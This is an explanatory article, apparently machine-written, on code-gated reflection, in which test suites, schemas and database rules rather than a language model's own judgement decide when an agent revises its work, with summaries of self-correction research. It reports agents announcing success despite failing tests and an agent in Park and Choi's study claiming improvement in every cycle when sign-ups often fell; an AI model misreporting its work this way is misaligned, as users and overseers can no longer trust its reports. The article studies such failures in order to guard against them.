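# Code-gated reflection: letting program checks, not the model's own judgement, decide when a language-model agent revises its work

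## What is code-gated reflection?

In code-gated reflection, an ordinary computer program, rather than the language model, determines when the model's work needs revision and when a revision is good enough. The program might be a test suite, a file-format check, or a database query. The model still does all the writing and rewriting, but its own claim that the work is finished has no effect.

Engineers use the technique mainly in agents. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. It calls tools (a search engine, a code interpreter, a booking system), receives the results as new text, and continues until it stops or something stops it. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, divide one turn of the loop into an observation, an update to memory, a plan, an action and feedback that leads to the next observation. In ReAct, the prevailing design,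 the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, point out that this leaves one model to choose a strategy, choose and format each action, and judge whether the result is adequate. Nothing outside the model can reject the result. Such an agent has no way to report that it is stuck, so it continues until it reaches a limit on steps or tokens.

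The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, passes messages, enforces limits and stores records. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) give practical reasons for putting control in the harness rather than the prompt. If the loop exists only as instructions, the model has to track the state of the task, count its own calls and judge whether it has finished, all while writing the next attempt. Code does this bookkeeping exactly and can replay a failure later. This is an argument from design, since their experiments compare kinds of feedback rather than code control with prompt control.

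### Reflection, judges and gates

*Reflection* is a step in which the model reviews its earlier output or actions and may revise them. Designs differ in what determines whether the work is right. In *unaided self-critique*, which some papers call intrinsic self-correction, the model decides without any outside signal. A *judge* is a language model that rates or approves work on request. Its verdict is still a model output, even when a different model did the work. A *gate* is a deterministic program that inspects an output, action or report and returns pass or reject. The harness enforces the gate's verdict.

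Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate on tool calls as a function:

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The function doesn't call a model or write to the database. A gate on program code works the same way, with the code and its tests as inputs.

Code-gated reflection requires that a check be enforced as well as run. An agent that runs a test suite, gets a failure and announces success anyway is not gated, because the failure did not block it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) separates the check from the rule that acts on it. In its account, the harness determines when the check runs, which evidence it receives and whether a rejection blocks the next step. Afoud and Wu likewise require a binding verdict, not advice the model may ignore. They also distinguish gates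 from *guards*, which control the loop without evaluating correctness, for instance by ending a run when the output is unreadable.

A check called a "gate" may be done by a model rather than by plain code. In *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, a "finish gate" runs when the main agent declares itself done. The gate receives the task instruction and access to the machine, but none of the main agent's messages or explanations. It looks for the requested result in the saved files, and if it rejects the work, the main agent tries again, for up to three rounds. The gate appears to be a second agent, so the decision to revise would still depend on a model's judgement, though one based on unusually good evidence.

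### The loop, step by step

1. The model produces a candidate, such as a piece of code, a plan or an answer.
2. A program checks the candidate.
3. On a pass, the harness accepts the candidate and the loop ends.
4. On a reject, the harness sends the reason back to the model, which reflects and writes a revision. The revision goes to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rejections the harness stops the loop and the agent *abstains*: it reports that it has no accepted answer, instead of handing over an unchecked one.

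Ray and Goyal's harness follows steps 1 to 4 and caps the number of model calls, at four in their main experiment. Step 5 is prominent in Afoud and Wu's design, where an abstention also includes the level of checking at which the work failed. Because the number of rejections is limited and code decides every transition, each run ends in an accepted answer or an abstention, however badly the model performs.

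Some gates can abstain before the tries run out. *FinVerify* (2026), a checker for financial agents, has a "proof gate" that accepts a claim only when every required check passes, and rejects it only when a deterministic check proves a violation. If a check cannot finish, or if no check applies, the gate returns "abstain".

### A small example

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes one that sorts the list and returns the item at position `len(numbers) // 2`, counting from zero. For `[3, 1, 2]` the function returns 2, which is right. For `[1, 3, 5, 7]` it returns 5, but the true median is 4, halfway between 3 and 5.

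Under unaided self-critique, the harness prompts the model to review the function. The model may catch the mistake. It may instead write "the function sorts the list and returns the middle element, which is correct", and the loop then ends with the wrong function because the model's verdict is the stopping rule. The model may also find fault with the sorting, which works, and break it in the revision.

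With a gate, the harness runs both lists as tests. The second test fails, and the harness sends the model its code and a message such as "median([1, 3, 5, 7]) returned 5, expected 4", without asking whether the function is right. The model writes that a list of even length has two middle items and revises the function to average them. The harness runs both tests again and accepts the revision because both pass. If every permitted revision had failed, the user would have received the failing test instead of a function.

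Suppose the model had instead revised the function to average the smallest and largest items whenever the length is even. That also gives 4 for `[1, 3, 5, 7]`, so the gate passes it, but the function returns 5.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, where the median is 2.5. This is a *false acceptance*, in which the check passes work that is wrong. The opposite error, *false rejection*, is just as easy to produce. If the test checks that the printed text is "4", a correct function that prints "4.0" fails, and the model tries to repair correct code.

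A deterministic gate gives the same candidate the same verdict every time, but as Afoud and Wu point out, that verdict may be wrong. Repeatability is still useful. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of agent harnesses, notes that a reader can re-derive a deterministic verdict but has to take a model's verdict on trust. If the gate were a model, its rate of false acceptances would also be specific to "that model on that day". The same paper concedes that a checker's author can build their own blind spots into the gate.

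### Four places for a gate

- A *trigger gate* decides whether the harness asks the model to reflect at all.
- An *acceptance gate* decides whether a revision replaces the earlier version.
- An *action gate* checks a proposed tool call before the harness carries it out.
- A *report gate* compares the agent's final claims with records of what the agent did.

One program can act as more than one of these gates. The two median tests acted as a trigger gate on the first draft and as an acceptance gate on the revision. The airline booking agent in Reddy and colleagues' experiments has an action gate. Before a cancellation goes through, a short program looks up the fare class, timing, insurance and flown segments, and blocks the cancellation if the airline's policy forbids it. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a gate on reports, which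 every claim of completion must pass through along with its evidence. That gate is read-only by design, because if it could quietly repair faulty work and then pass it, readers of the log could no longer tell checking from repair.

### Where the idea came from

Four papers from the spring of 2023 supply most of the parts. All of them used models that are now several generations old.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the purest case of self-critique. One model writes an output, gives feedback on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds or until its own feedback contains a signal to stop. With GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, several of which were matters of taste, such as dialogue and code readability. On maths problems the gain was only 0 to 0.2 points, but it was more than 5 points when an outside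 source flagged the wrong answers, which amounts to adding a trigger gate to the same reflection.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, used a separate component to judge the agent's attempts. An actor attempted the task, an evaluator scored the attempt, and a reflection step turned the score into a written lesson for the next try. The evaluator changed with the task. In a text-based household game, one version was a hand-written rule that triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. On coding tasks, the model wrote up to six unit tests and the system ran them, so a program was already deciding when reflection should stop, although it relied on the model's own tests.

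Shinn and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time, using GPT-4 on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust.

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without written reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not tell whether its code was already right and kept making harmful edits. When it had tests but no written reflection, the tests caught errors but the fixes did not address them. These results suggest that neither the gate nor the reflection helps without the other, but the evidence is thin because each eight-point gap is only four problems. Tests that a model writes for itself also miss some errors. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, 16% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval, another Python benchmark.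 MBPP in Python was also the only benchmark where Reflexion scored below plain GPT-4, at 77% against 80%.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, April 2023) used both approaches. For translating C++ into Python, each problem had ten unit tests. The system debugged a translation only if it failed a test, and repeated this until every test passed or it reached the limit on rounds. For turning questions into database queries there were no tests, so the model explained its query in words, compared the explanation with the question, and decided for itself whether the query was right. Accuracy rose by up to 12% on the coding tasks with tests and by 2 to 3% on the database queries. Because the tasks differ, comparing the two gains does not show how much the tests alone contributed.

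*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), which followed in May, sits between self-critique and gating. It lets the model consult a search engine or a code interpreter before writing its critique, but the model's critique still determines when the loop stops, which happens when it indicates that the answer is correct. Outside evidence still improved results on AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous factual questions. ChatGPT's F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) rose from 64.3 to 74.9 with search, but only to 67.3 when the model had to generate the evidence itself.

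### Names

"Code-gated reflection" is a descriptive label, as the field has not settled on a term. Reddy and colleagues write of "deterministic gates". *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* uses "verify-gated completion", which covers only gates on claims that a task is done. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a broader heading, "validation and constraint enforcement", in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. A survey of agentic reasoning by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) has a category called "validator-driven feedback", and Huang (2026) uses "structural harnessing" in *ReFlect*.

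These terms don't all cover the same methods. Liu and colleagues describe validator-driven feedback as mostly plain retrying, in which the system samples again until something passes and the model isn't told what went wrong. They class Reflexion as self-generated critique. Huang lists Reflexion's means of detecting errors as feedback from the environment, but still groups it with Self-Refine and CRITIC as "LLM-judged self-correction". Both labels suit Reflexion's written lessons but not its coding loop, where test results decided whether the model got another turn.

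Reddy and colleagues hold that gates are not reflection, because in reflection a model critiques its own reasoning, while a gate only computes a verdict on a proposed action. That is true of the gate alone. But when one of their gates blocks a call, the agent receives a structured reason and may plan again. If it changes its plan because of the rejection, it is doing code-gated reflection.

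## Why does a model's unaided review of its own work often fail?

A gate is worth the effort of writing because a model often can't catch its mistakes by rereading its work. The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, in which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated several published self-correction experiments but removed the answer key.

### The 2023 result

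The experiments used three prompts, which asked the model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The model reviewed and revised its answer for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions that need common sense) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts).

Earlier papers, including Reflexion, had reported large gains on these benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also got gains when the harness compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop once the two matched. Under that rule the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so revision can't lower its score. On multiple-choice questions, even random guessing would raise the score. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer, revision lowered its score.

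| Model and benchmark | One answer | Review, key ends the loop | Two rounds of review, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key was in effect a perfect gate, triggering revision exactly when an answer was wrong. Self-Refine's maths results fit the same pattern, since they barely improved until an outside source flagged the wrong answers.

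When asked to review its answers on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it switched, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Results were worse on CommonSenseQA, probably because its wrong options are also plausible and a prompt that asks for problems pushes the model toward one of them. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none improved the results.

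"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also criticizes the comparisons in earlier papers. Self-Refine had reported a rise from 44% to 67% on a constrained-writing task, but its feedback prompt spelled out requirements that the first prompt had left vague. With clear instructions from the start, a single attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. Comparisons should also account for the extra model calls, which could instead produce several independent answers for a majority vote. On GSM8K, a vote over nine GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2%, while a debate among three copies of the model, which also used nine responses, scored 83.0%.

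### Do newer models do better?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, so the result needs retesting. In May 2026 Fan Huang, who wrote *ReFlect* and is not the Jie Huang of the 2023 paper, published a pilot study of 360 runs with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. The study used ten problems from each of six domains: code repair, questions about scientific papers, formal logic, olympiad maths, household planning and financial tables. Each model attempted every problem by answering directly, with ReAct, and with ReAct plus a self-check every three steps. The self-check covered the state of the task, consistency, assumptions, direction and what to do next.

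The self-checking version never beat either of the others in any domain. Over 90% of the reflection blocks were boilerplate statements that the work had no issues and was on track. Reflection changed an answer in 1 of 60 runs with Qwen and in 0 of 60 with Llama. It also added so much text that a quarter of the Llama runs hit their length limit before finishing.

These models hardly revised at all, unlike GPT-3.5 in 2023, which revised too readily on CommonSenseQA. Huang attributes the failure to having the model reason and audit its reasoning in one stream of text. That may be part of the problem, but separating the two doesn't solve it. In the same paper's larger test of 300 problems, Self-Refine, which critiques in separate calls, averaged 13.4% across the two models, against 15.0% for direct answers. The pilot also tested only one rather weak kind of review, a checklist that runs on a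 timer whether or not anything has gone wrong.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and models revise their own answers. Crowdworkers and five models (Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1) answered a question, then saw the question and their answer again and could keep or change it. On MalAlgoQA, a four-option test of mathematical reasoning, people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the models' changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.5. When the task was to guess the star rating behind a film review, people's squared error fell by 18%, while every model's error rose, by between 5% and 29%. Accuracy on MalAlgoQA also fell for two later models, from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2.

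As a further control, Tao and colleagues had each model answer a second time without seeing its first answer, and repeated this ten times. On MalAlgoQA, four of the five models scored about the same whether they revised an answer or started again, and Claude 3.5 did slightly worse when revising. They conclude that "reflection" is mostly a fresh attempt made with the old answer in view. They also state that revision never significantly beat a fresh attempt, but their table of tests contains one exception. On a set of questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when starting again.

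Tao and colleagues argue that a model rereading its own answer gets no new information about the truth, so its uncertainty cannot fall. This can't be the whole explanation, because the crowdworkers got no new information either and did not fail. A second look can include work that the first one skipped, such as substituting a solution back into the equation. The models mostly didn't do this, though in principle they could have.

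Some of the accuracy loss also came from the wording of the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When a neutral prompt told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific error, they revised much less and lost less accuracy on the film ratings, though they still lost some.

The newest evidence, on models from late 2026, comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). *BOBA* gave reviewing models finished code, without naming its author, and asked whether it was correct. The reviewers, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were right 53% of the time. In the main experiment, ten coding agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. The agents wrote and ran their own tests before submitting, but those tests barely lowered the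 chance of a missed mistake. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains, which rose to 59% when they were told only that verification had failed and given one attempt at repair.

Finding bugs and judging whether a change has any are different skills, so that 53% is consistent with how good models have become at code review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), the top five findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 71.9% of the known bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6. But a reviewer that lists five possible bugs for every change can find most of the real ones and still be unable to tell whether a particular change has any. A loop needs that second ability to stop at the right time.

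### Finding an error and fixing it

A model may fail to correct itself because it doesn't notice the error, or because it notices but can't produce anything better. Tao and colleagues measured these two causes separately.

To measure error detection, they counted how often each model changed its wrong answers and its right ones. On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so the models could partly detect their errors. On the film ratings, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6.

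In the correction test, each model was told whether its first answer was right, but not which option was correct. A model that dropped its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, Claude 3.5 fixed 37.2%, and GPT-4o was at chance with 33.4%. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only about 17%, well below chance, so telling them they were wrong didn't remove whatever had led them to a wrong answer.

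All five models nevertheless scored higher with this signal than with self-reflection, by 1.1 to 7.4 points. Much of the gain, especially for the weaker models, came from leaving right answers alone, since the models kept at least 97% of the answers marked correct. The answer key had also protected right answers in the 2023 experiments. Outside verdicts can therefore help even a model that is bad at fixing wrong answers.

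A model can also correct errors it fails to detect, by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) describes a Claude model that detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them. Its correction rate dropped to 12.8% when it first guessed where its error was and then used the guess as a hint. DeepSeek, the most accurate model in the study at 94%, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. The few errors a strong model makes are probably the hard ones. These rates don't measure how the same prompting affects answers that were already right.

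Models miss errors that they have the knowledge to catch, partly because they don't start looking for them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same error in their own output and in text from someone else. They often corrected it in the other person's text but not in their own. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), appending the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, which suggests that the models already had the ability to correct themselves but that ordinary generation rarely triggered it.

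However, prompting is unlikely to help a model catch every error. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, models checking answers favoured their own over those of other models, and on average this preference was stronger when their own answers were wrong. Whatever misled a model the first time, such as a misread image, may mislead it again when it checks. This explanation is likelier than a general preference for its own style, which would have shown up equally on right and wrong answers.

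Current agents also struggle to repair their mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one more round, the agents fixed between a tenth and a third of the requests they had got wrong.

### When the evidence lies outside the text

When an agent works for hours on an open-ended goal, its files and messages may also lack the facts that would show whether it is succeeding. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a small test of this with an agent that edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator on a network the agent could not reach calculated sign-ups from four features of the site: a clear call-to-action button, page size, the number of steps and the length of the text. Park and Choi ran three versions of the loop three times each, with six editing cycles per run. The versions differed only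 in what decided whether an edit went live.

| What approves an edit | Edits approved per run | Approved edits that did not raise sign-ups | Final sign-ups (33.3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 6.0 of 6 | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files and changes | 3.0 of 6 | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 2.7 of 6 | 0% (by definition) | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed flat or fell in 56% of them. In one run, the agent first removed needless steps and added a clear button, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added testimonials and similar decoration, which is standard marketing advice, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent reported each of these edits as an improvement, and nothing in its files contradicted the reports.

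Park and Choi told the stronger model, which acted as judge, to demand evidence, reject edits by default and remember that decorative edits can hurt. It still approved many harmful edits and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. They then gave it a task with five requirements that could be checked in the files, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. On this task it approved no useless edits, so the judge could apply a standard when it could see the relevant facts. The agent's own claims were a poor guide even here, and half of the edits accepted because of them achieved nothing.

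The simulator's gate has an error rate of zero by construction, because it approves an edit only if the count rises. The informative results are the other two versions' error rates and the difference in final sign-ups. Park and Choi tested only one unnamed agent model, with three runs per version, and wrote the formula themselves, so the gap could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere. The self-approval version was also a weak form of review, because it passed any edit that came with a reason and never required the agent to argue against its own change. A variant in which the simulator's gate returned only "accepted" or "rejected", without the count, ended at 110.0 sign-ups. This suggests that most of the benefit came from rejecting bad edits rather than from the extra information.

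### Where unaided review helps

There is also good evidence that unaided review can help. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task and found gains on most of them. The largest gains were on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that make a logical formula hold. Such values are hard to find but simple to check. After one revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. Across all five models, revision changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of the problems.

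The same procedure behaved quite differently on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Haiku's accuracy rose modestly, from 11.0% to 13.5%, but few of its correct answers stayed the same. Across all questions, it changed 8.5% from right to wrong and 11.0% from wrong to right, and only 2.5% were right both times. Haiku therefore seems to have been guessing again more than correcting its errors.

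Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern within a broad reasoning benchmark, where the gains were larger on sub-tasks with answers that are easy to verify (a correlation of 0.65). Unaided review seems to work best where a program could do the checking anyway, which weakens the case for doing without gates. For example, a few lines of code can check a SAT assignment exactly. The study also compared revision only with a single first answer, not with a fresh attempt or a majority vote, so its results don't separate the benefit of reviewing from the benefit of extra computation.

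Models can review their own work reasonably well on less mechanical tasks if they write their reasoning as a series of separate thoughts. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that worked this way judged their own answers with 70 to 87% accuracy and fixed more answers than they broke. Their weak point was again deciding when to stop. They stopped revising an answer once they judged it correct, and over successive rounds they became worse at identifying the correct answers among those that remained.

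*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is the widest survey of gains and losses from self-revision, covering 82 combinations of 29 open-weight models and three benchmarks. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of them. Some gains and losses were large. On Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7% and lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 81.7% to 40.4%.

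A net gain in accuracy can hide new errors. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but the model also changed 19.1% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. The starting score is also suspiciously low, since Llama-2-70B, an older but larger model, scored 62% on a sample of the same benchmark in the 2023 tests. The set-up may have hampered the first attempt, in which case some of the gain came from giving the model a proper try at the problem.

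Zhang also trained a small classifier to decide whether to ask for a revision, using signals such as the model's confidence and the format of its answer. The classifier resembles a trigger gate, but it predicts whether revision will help instead of checking the answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% when it never revised, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% when the classifier decided. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, accuracy stayed at 56.1% with the classifier, although revision would have raised it by 27.6 points.

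Zhang's broader procedure chose among never revising, always revising and the learned rule for each combination of model and benchmark. It picked the learned rule in 50 of the 82 cases, but its choices still lowered accuracy in ten cases. These figures are exploratory, and Zhang could not confirm that every rule had been tested on examples outside its training data, so some of the scores may be too high.

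### A smaller job for the reviewer

If a model's review is unreliable, the harness can limit what the review can change. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that comments on pull requests. One agent explores the codebase and writes comments. A second model call then receives only the comments and the *diff*, the lines that the pull request adds or removes. This reviewer may delete a comment that the diff contradicts, but it may not rewrite or add comments. It must keep any comment that depends on code outside the diff, since the first agent may have found evidence there that the reviewer lacks. If the reviewer's reply is unreadable, the harness keeps every comment.

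Because the reviewer is still a model, this check relies on judgement rather than code. But the reviewer compares a specific claim with a specific text, which is closer to checking a proposed solution to a SAT problem than to deciding whether a piece of work is good. It cannot turn a correct comment into a false one, though it can delete a good comment or miss a bad one.

With Claude Opus 4.6, 33.9% of OpenCodeReview's comments matched an issue that experts had confirmed, compared with 7.2% for Claude Code's review command running the same model. However, OpenCodeReview found fewer of the confirmed issues, 20.0% against 28.9%. Li and colleagues attribute much of the precision to the deletion step. But their system also selects files by fixed rules and limits the agent's tools, and they did not test it without the deletion step, so that step's share of the improvement is unknown.

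## What can be checked in code, and where in the loop do the checks go?

A program can check an agent's work only against something it can compute or look up: a format, a compiler's rules, a source text, the expected output for a known input, the contents of a database, or a result it works out independently. This list runs roughly from weak checks to strong ones, where a strong check is one that few wrong outputs can pass. However, a detailed format check can exclude more errors than a careless unit test.

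### From format to recomputation

A *schema* lists the fields that an output must have and the type of value in each. A program can use a schema to reject an invoice record that has no date, or that has words where the amount should be, but a wrong date in the right format passes. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for 21 models that extracted data from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and only 46.9% of its replies had every value right. A typical error was listing "American country music artist" as an occupation when the source supports only "country music artist". The scoring also counts a correct value in the wrong position in a list as an error, so some of these failures would do no harm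 in practice.

The gap between validity and correctness also depends on the task. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), automated scoring flagged far more errors in schema-valid outputs for data extraction and compliance questions than for summaries. The paper recommends reporting validity and correctness separately.

Compilers and type checkers also test whether the parts of a program fit together, for example whether a function exists and is given the right type of value. *HELIOS* (2026) is a system for decompilation, which turns machine code back into readable source code. When it sent compiler errors back to the model, the share of GPT-4.1 Mini's outputs that compiled rose from 89.6% to 96.5%, and the share that worked correctly rose from 50.3% to 55.9%. Gemini-2.0-Flash ended at 94.9% and 53.2%. For both models, more than two in five of the programs that compiled still did not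 work correctly.

A compile check can run before a program is finished. *Generative Compilation* (2026) fills in the missing end of a half-written Rust program so that the standard compiler can check it. This catches many errors close to where the model made them, and it produced more working programs than compiling only at the end.

When an answer should come from documents, a program can check whether its quotations appear in them. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbnb agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, that writes guidance for customer-support staff and supports it with quotations from internal articles. A script saves the output only if every quotation appears word for word in the article it cites. This excludes invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or incomplete. In 22 of 132 cases, a GPT-4.1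 judge found that the quotations were not enough to reconstruct the right procedure. Bako and colleagues trace this to gaps in the articles themselves, which a text search cannot detect.

Text matching also rejects good quotations. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark on professional ethics, a model judge quoted fragments of the answers to support 1,343 verdicts. Strict matching rejected 506 fragments. Of these, 288 differed from the answer only in formatting symbols, 133 were shortened or reordered, and just 85 did not occur in the answer at all.

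*GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions on Canadian law, handles this problem with a series of looser matches. The program first looks for identical text, then ignores spacing and punctuation, and then accepts separate fragments if each one occurs in the statute. Lawyers do quote in fragments, but the quotation could leave out an exception that stood between them. Each looser match therefore avoids some false rejections but may allow false acceptances.

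Unit tests run the code and check that it behaves as expected. Afoud and Wu describe a software project whose timestamps lose their timezone. A patch passes the test written for that bug but breaks three other tests that read the old timestamp format, so the gate has to run the whole suite. Even a patch that passes the whole suite may not fix the underlying problem. A model cannot persuade a test runner to accept its code, but wrong code can pass incomplete tests, as 16% of the accepted MBPP solutions did in the Reflexion experiments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore goes too far when it calls the test runner an "incorruptible critic" that a model cannot persuade or fool.

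Rules on database state, such as the airline cancellation gate, compare a proposed action with records that the model did not write. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a harness in which code calculates dates, amounts and counts from tool records before the agent changes a booking or an account. The records don't show whether the customer asked for the change, so JevAct uses a separate model to check that.

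The strongest check is to recompute the result. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) generates simulated workplace projects and uses date arithmetic to test whether the tasks fit the schedule. It also checks that every file a task needs is listed as an output of an earlier task. This second check is much weaker because it compares only file names, so `risk_register.csv` passes whatever the file would contain.

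Recomputation also depends on correct inputs. A program that re-adds an invoice will catch a wrong total but not a line that the model misread. If code can compute the whole answer, there is little reason to ask a model for it. *WINSYN*, for example, has an option in which a scheduling program sets the dates itself.

### VReAct: matching checks to levels of a task

Every step of an agent's work can pass its own check and the whole can still be wrong. Afoud and Wu designed VReAct (September 2026) around this problem. They borrowed the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing of the same scope. VReAct has three levels: the user's request, the plan that divides it into subtasks, and the individual step. Afoud and Wu count a check as verification only if it meets four conditions:

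1. The verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
2. The verdict is binding, and the controlling program enforces it.
3. Each verifier inspects work at exactly one level, so a rejection shows which level failed and the agent redoes only that part.
4. Each level has a limited number of rejections, after which the agent abstains and names the level that failed.

Under the first condition, a separate call to the same model can count as external. The judges in Afoud and Wu's pilot used the same 8B model as the agent, and Afoud and Wu concede that these judges met the wording of the condition but not its intent.

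Each verifier consists of a gate and an optional judge. The gate runs first because it needs no model call, and the judge reviews only work that passes the gate. In the pilot, eleven gates checked the plan for faults such as duplicate subtasks or tools that don't exist. Seven more checked answers for faults such as an empty reply or a place name where the answer should have been a person. The loop also had three guards. When the agent repeated an action, one guard returned the cached result with a warning. Another ended runs whose output stayed unreadable, and the third shortened long search results.

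The pilot compared five versions of a Llama-3.1-8B agent on five questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose hardest questions require four linked facts. Each question came with twenty paragraphs, most of them distractors. Afoud and Wu built the verifiers for single steps and final answers, but not the one that tests whether subtask results fit together.

| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
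|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gates and guards, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates, guards and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gates, guards, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The two unverified versions never ended a run on their own. With a 12-step limit, they always reached it, and without a limit, they repeated one tool call until the model provider cut them off. The verified version without a planner answered in eight of ten runs and abstained in two. Those runs were two passes over the same five questions with identical results, so it effectively answered four of the five questions.

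Gates rejected answers 24 times, and in eight of those cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed. Judges rejected answers three times, and one of those rejections led to a correction. In that case the agent had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, and Afoud and Wu later caught the same fault with three lines of code. They suggest running a judge during development and writing a gate for each fault it catches repeatedly.

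Planning made the verified agent much worse. Only one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan succeeded, compared with 12 of the 15 that didn't carry one out. Four subtasks had to share 12 steps, which left no room for a failed search, and an error in one subtask carried over to the next. The model that judged the plans rejected all five because they didn't guarantee what a search would return, which no plan could do.

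One of the questions shows how an error spreads. The agent has to name the son of an Italian navigator. That navigator explored a continent's east coast on England's behalf, and Ignacio Esparza was born on the same continent. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent's plan had four subtasks:

1. Find the region where Esparza was born. The agent found Guadalajara in Mexico, which is correct.
2. Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region. The agent returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia, which is wrong.
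3. Find the explorer of the east coast of "the region" returned by subtask 2. The agent returned James Cook.
4. Find the navigator whose name is the result of subtask 3. The agent searched until its budget ran out.

The first three results passed their gates because each was non-empty, had the right type for its subtask, came from a search without errors and occurred in a retrieved paragraph. But subtask 3 needed a region, and subtask 2 had supplied a person. The missing verifier could have compared the two types and rejected the chain without calling a model. If subtask 2 had returned the wrong region, the types would have matched, and the verifier's judge would have had to catch the error.

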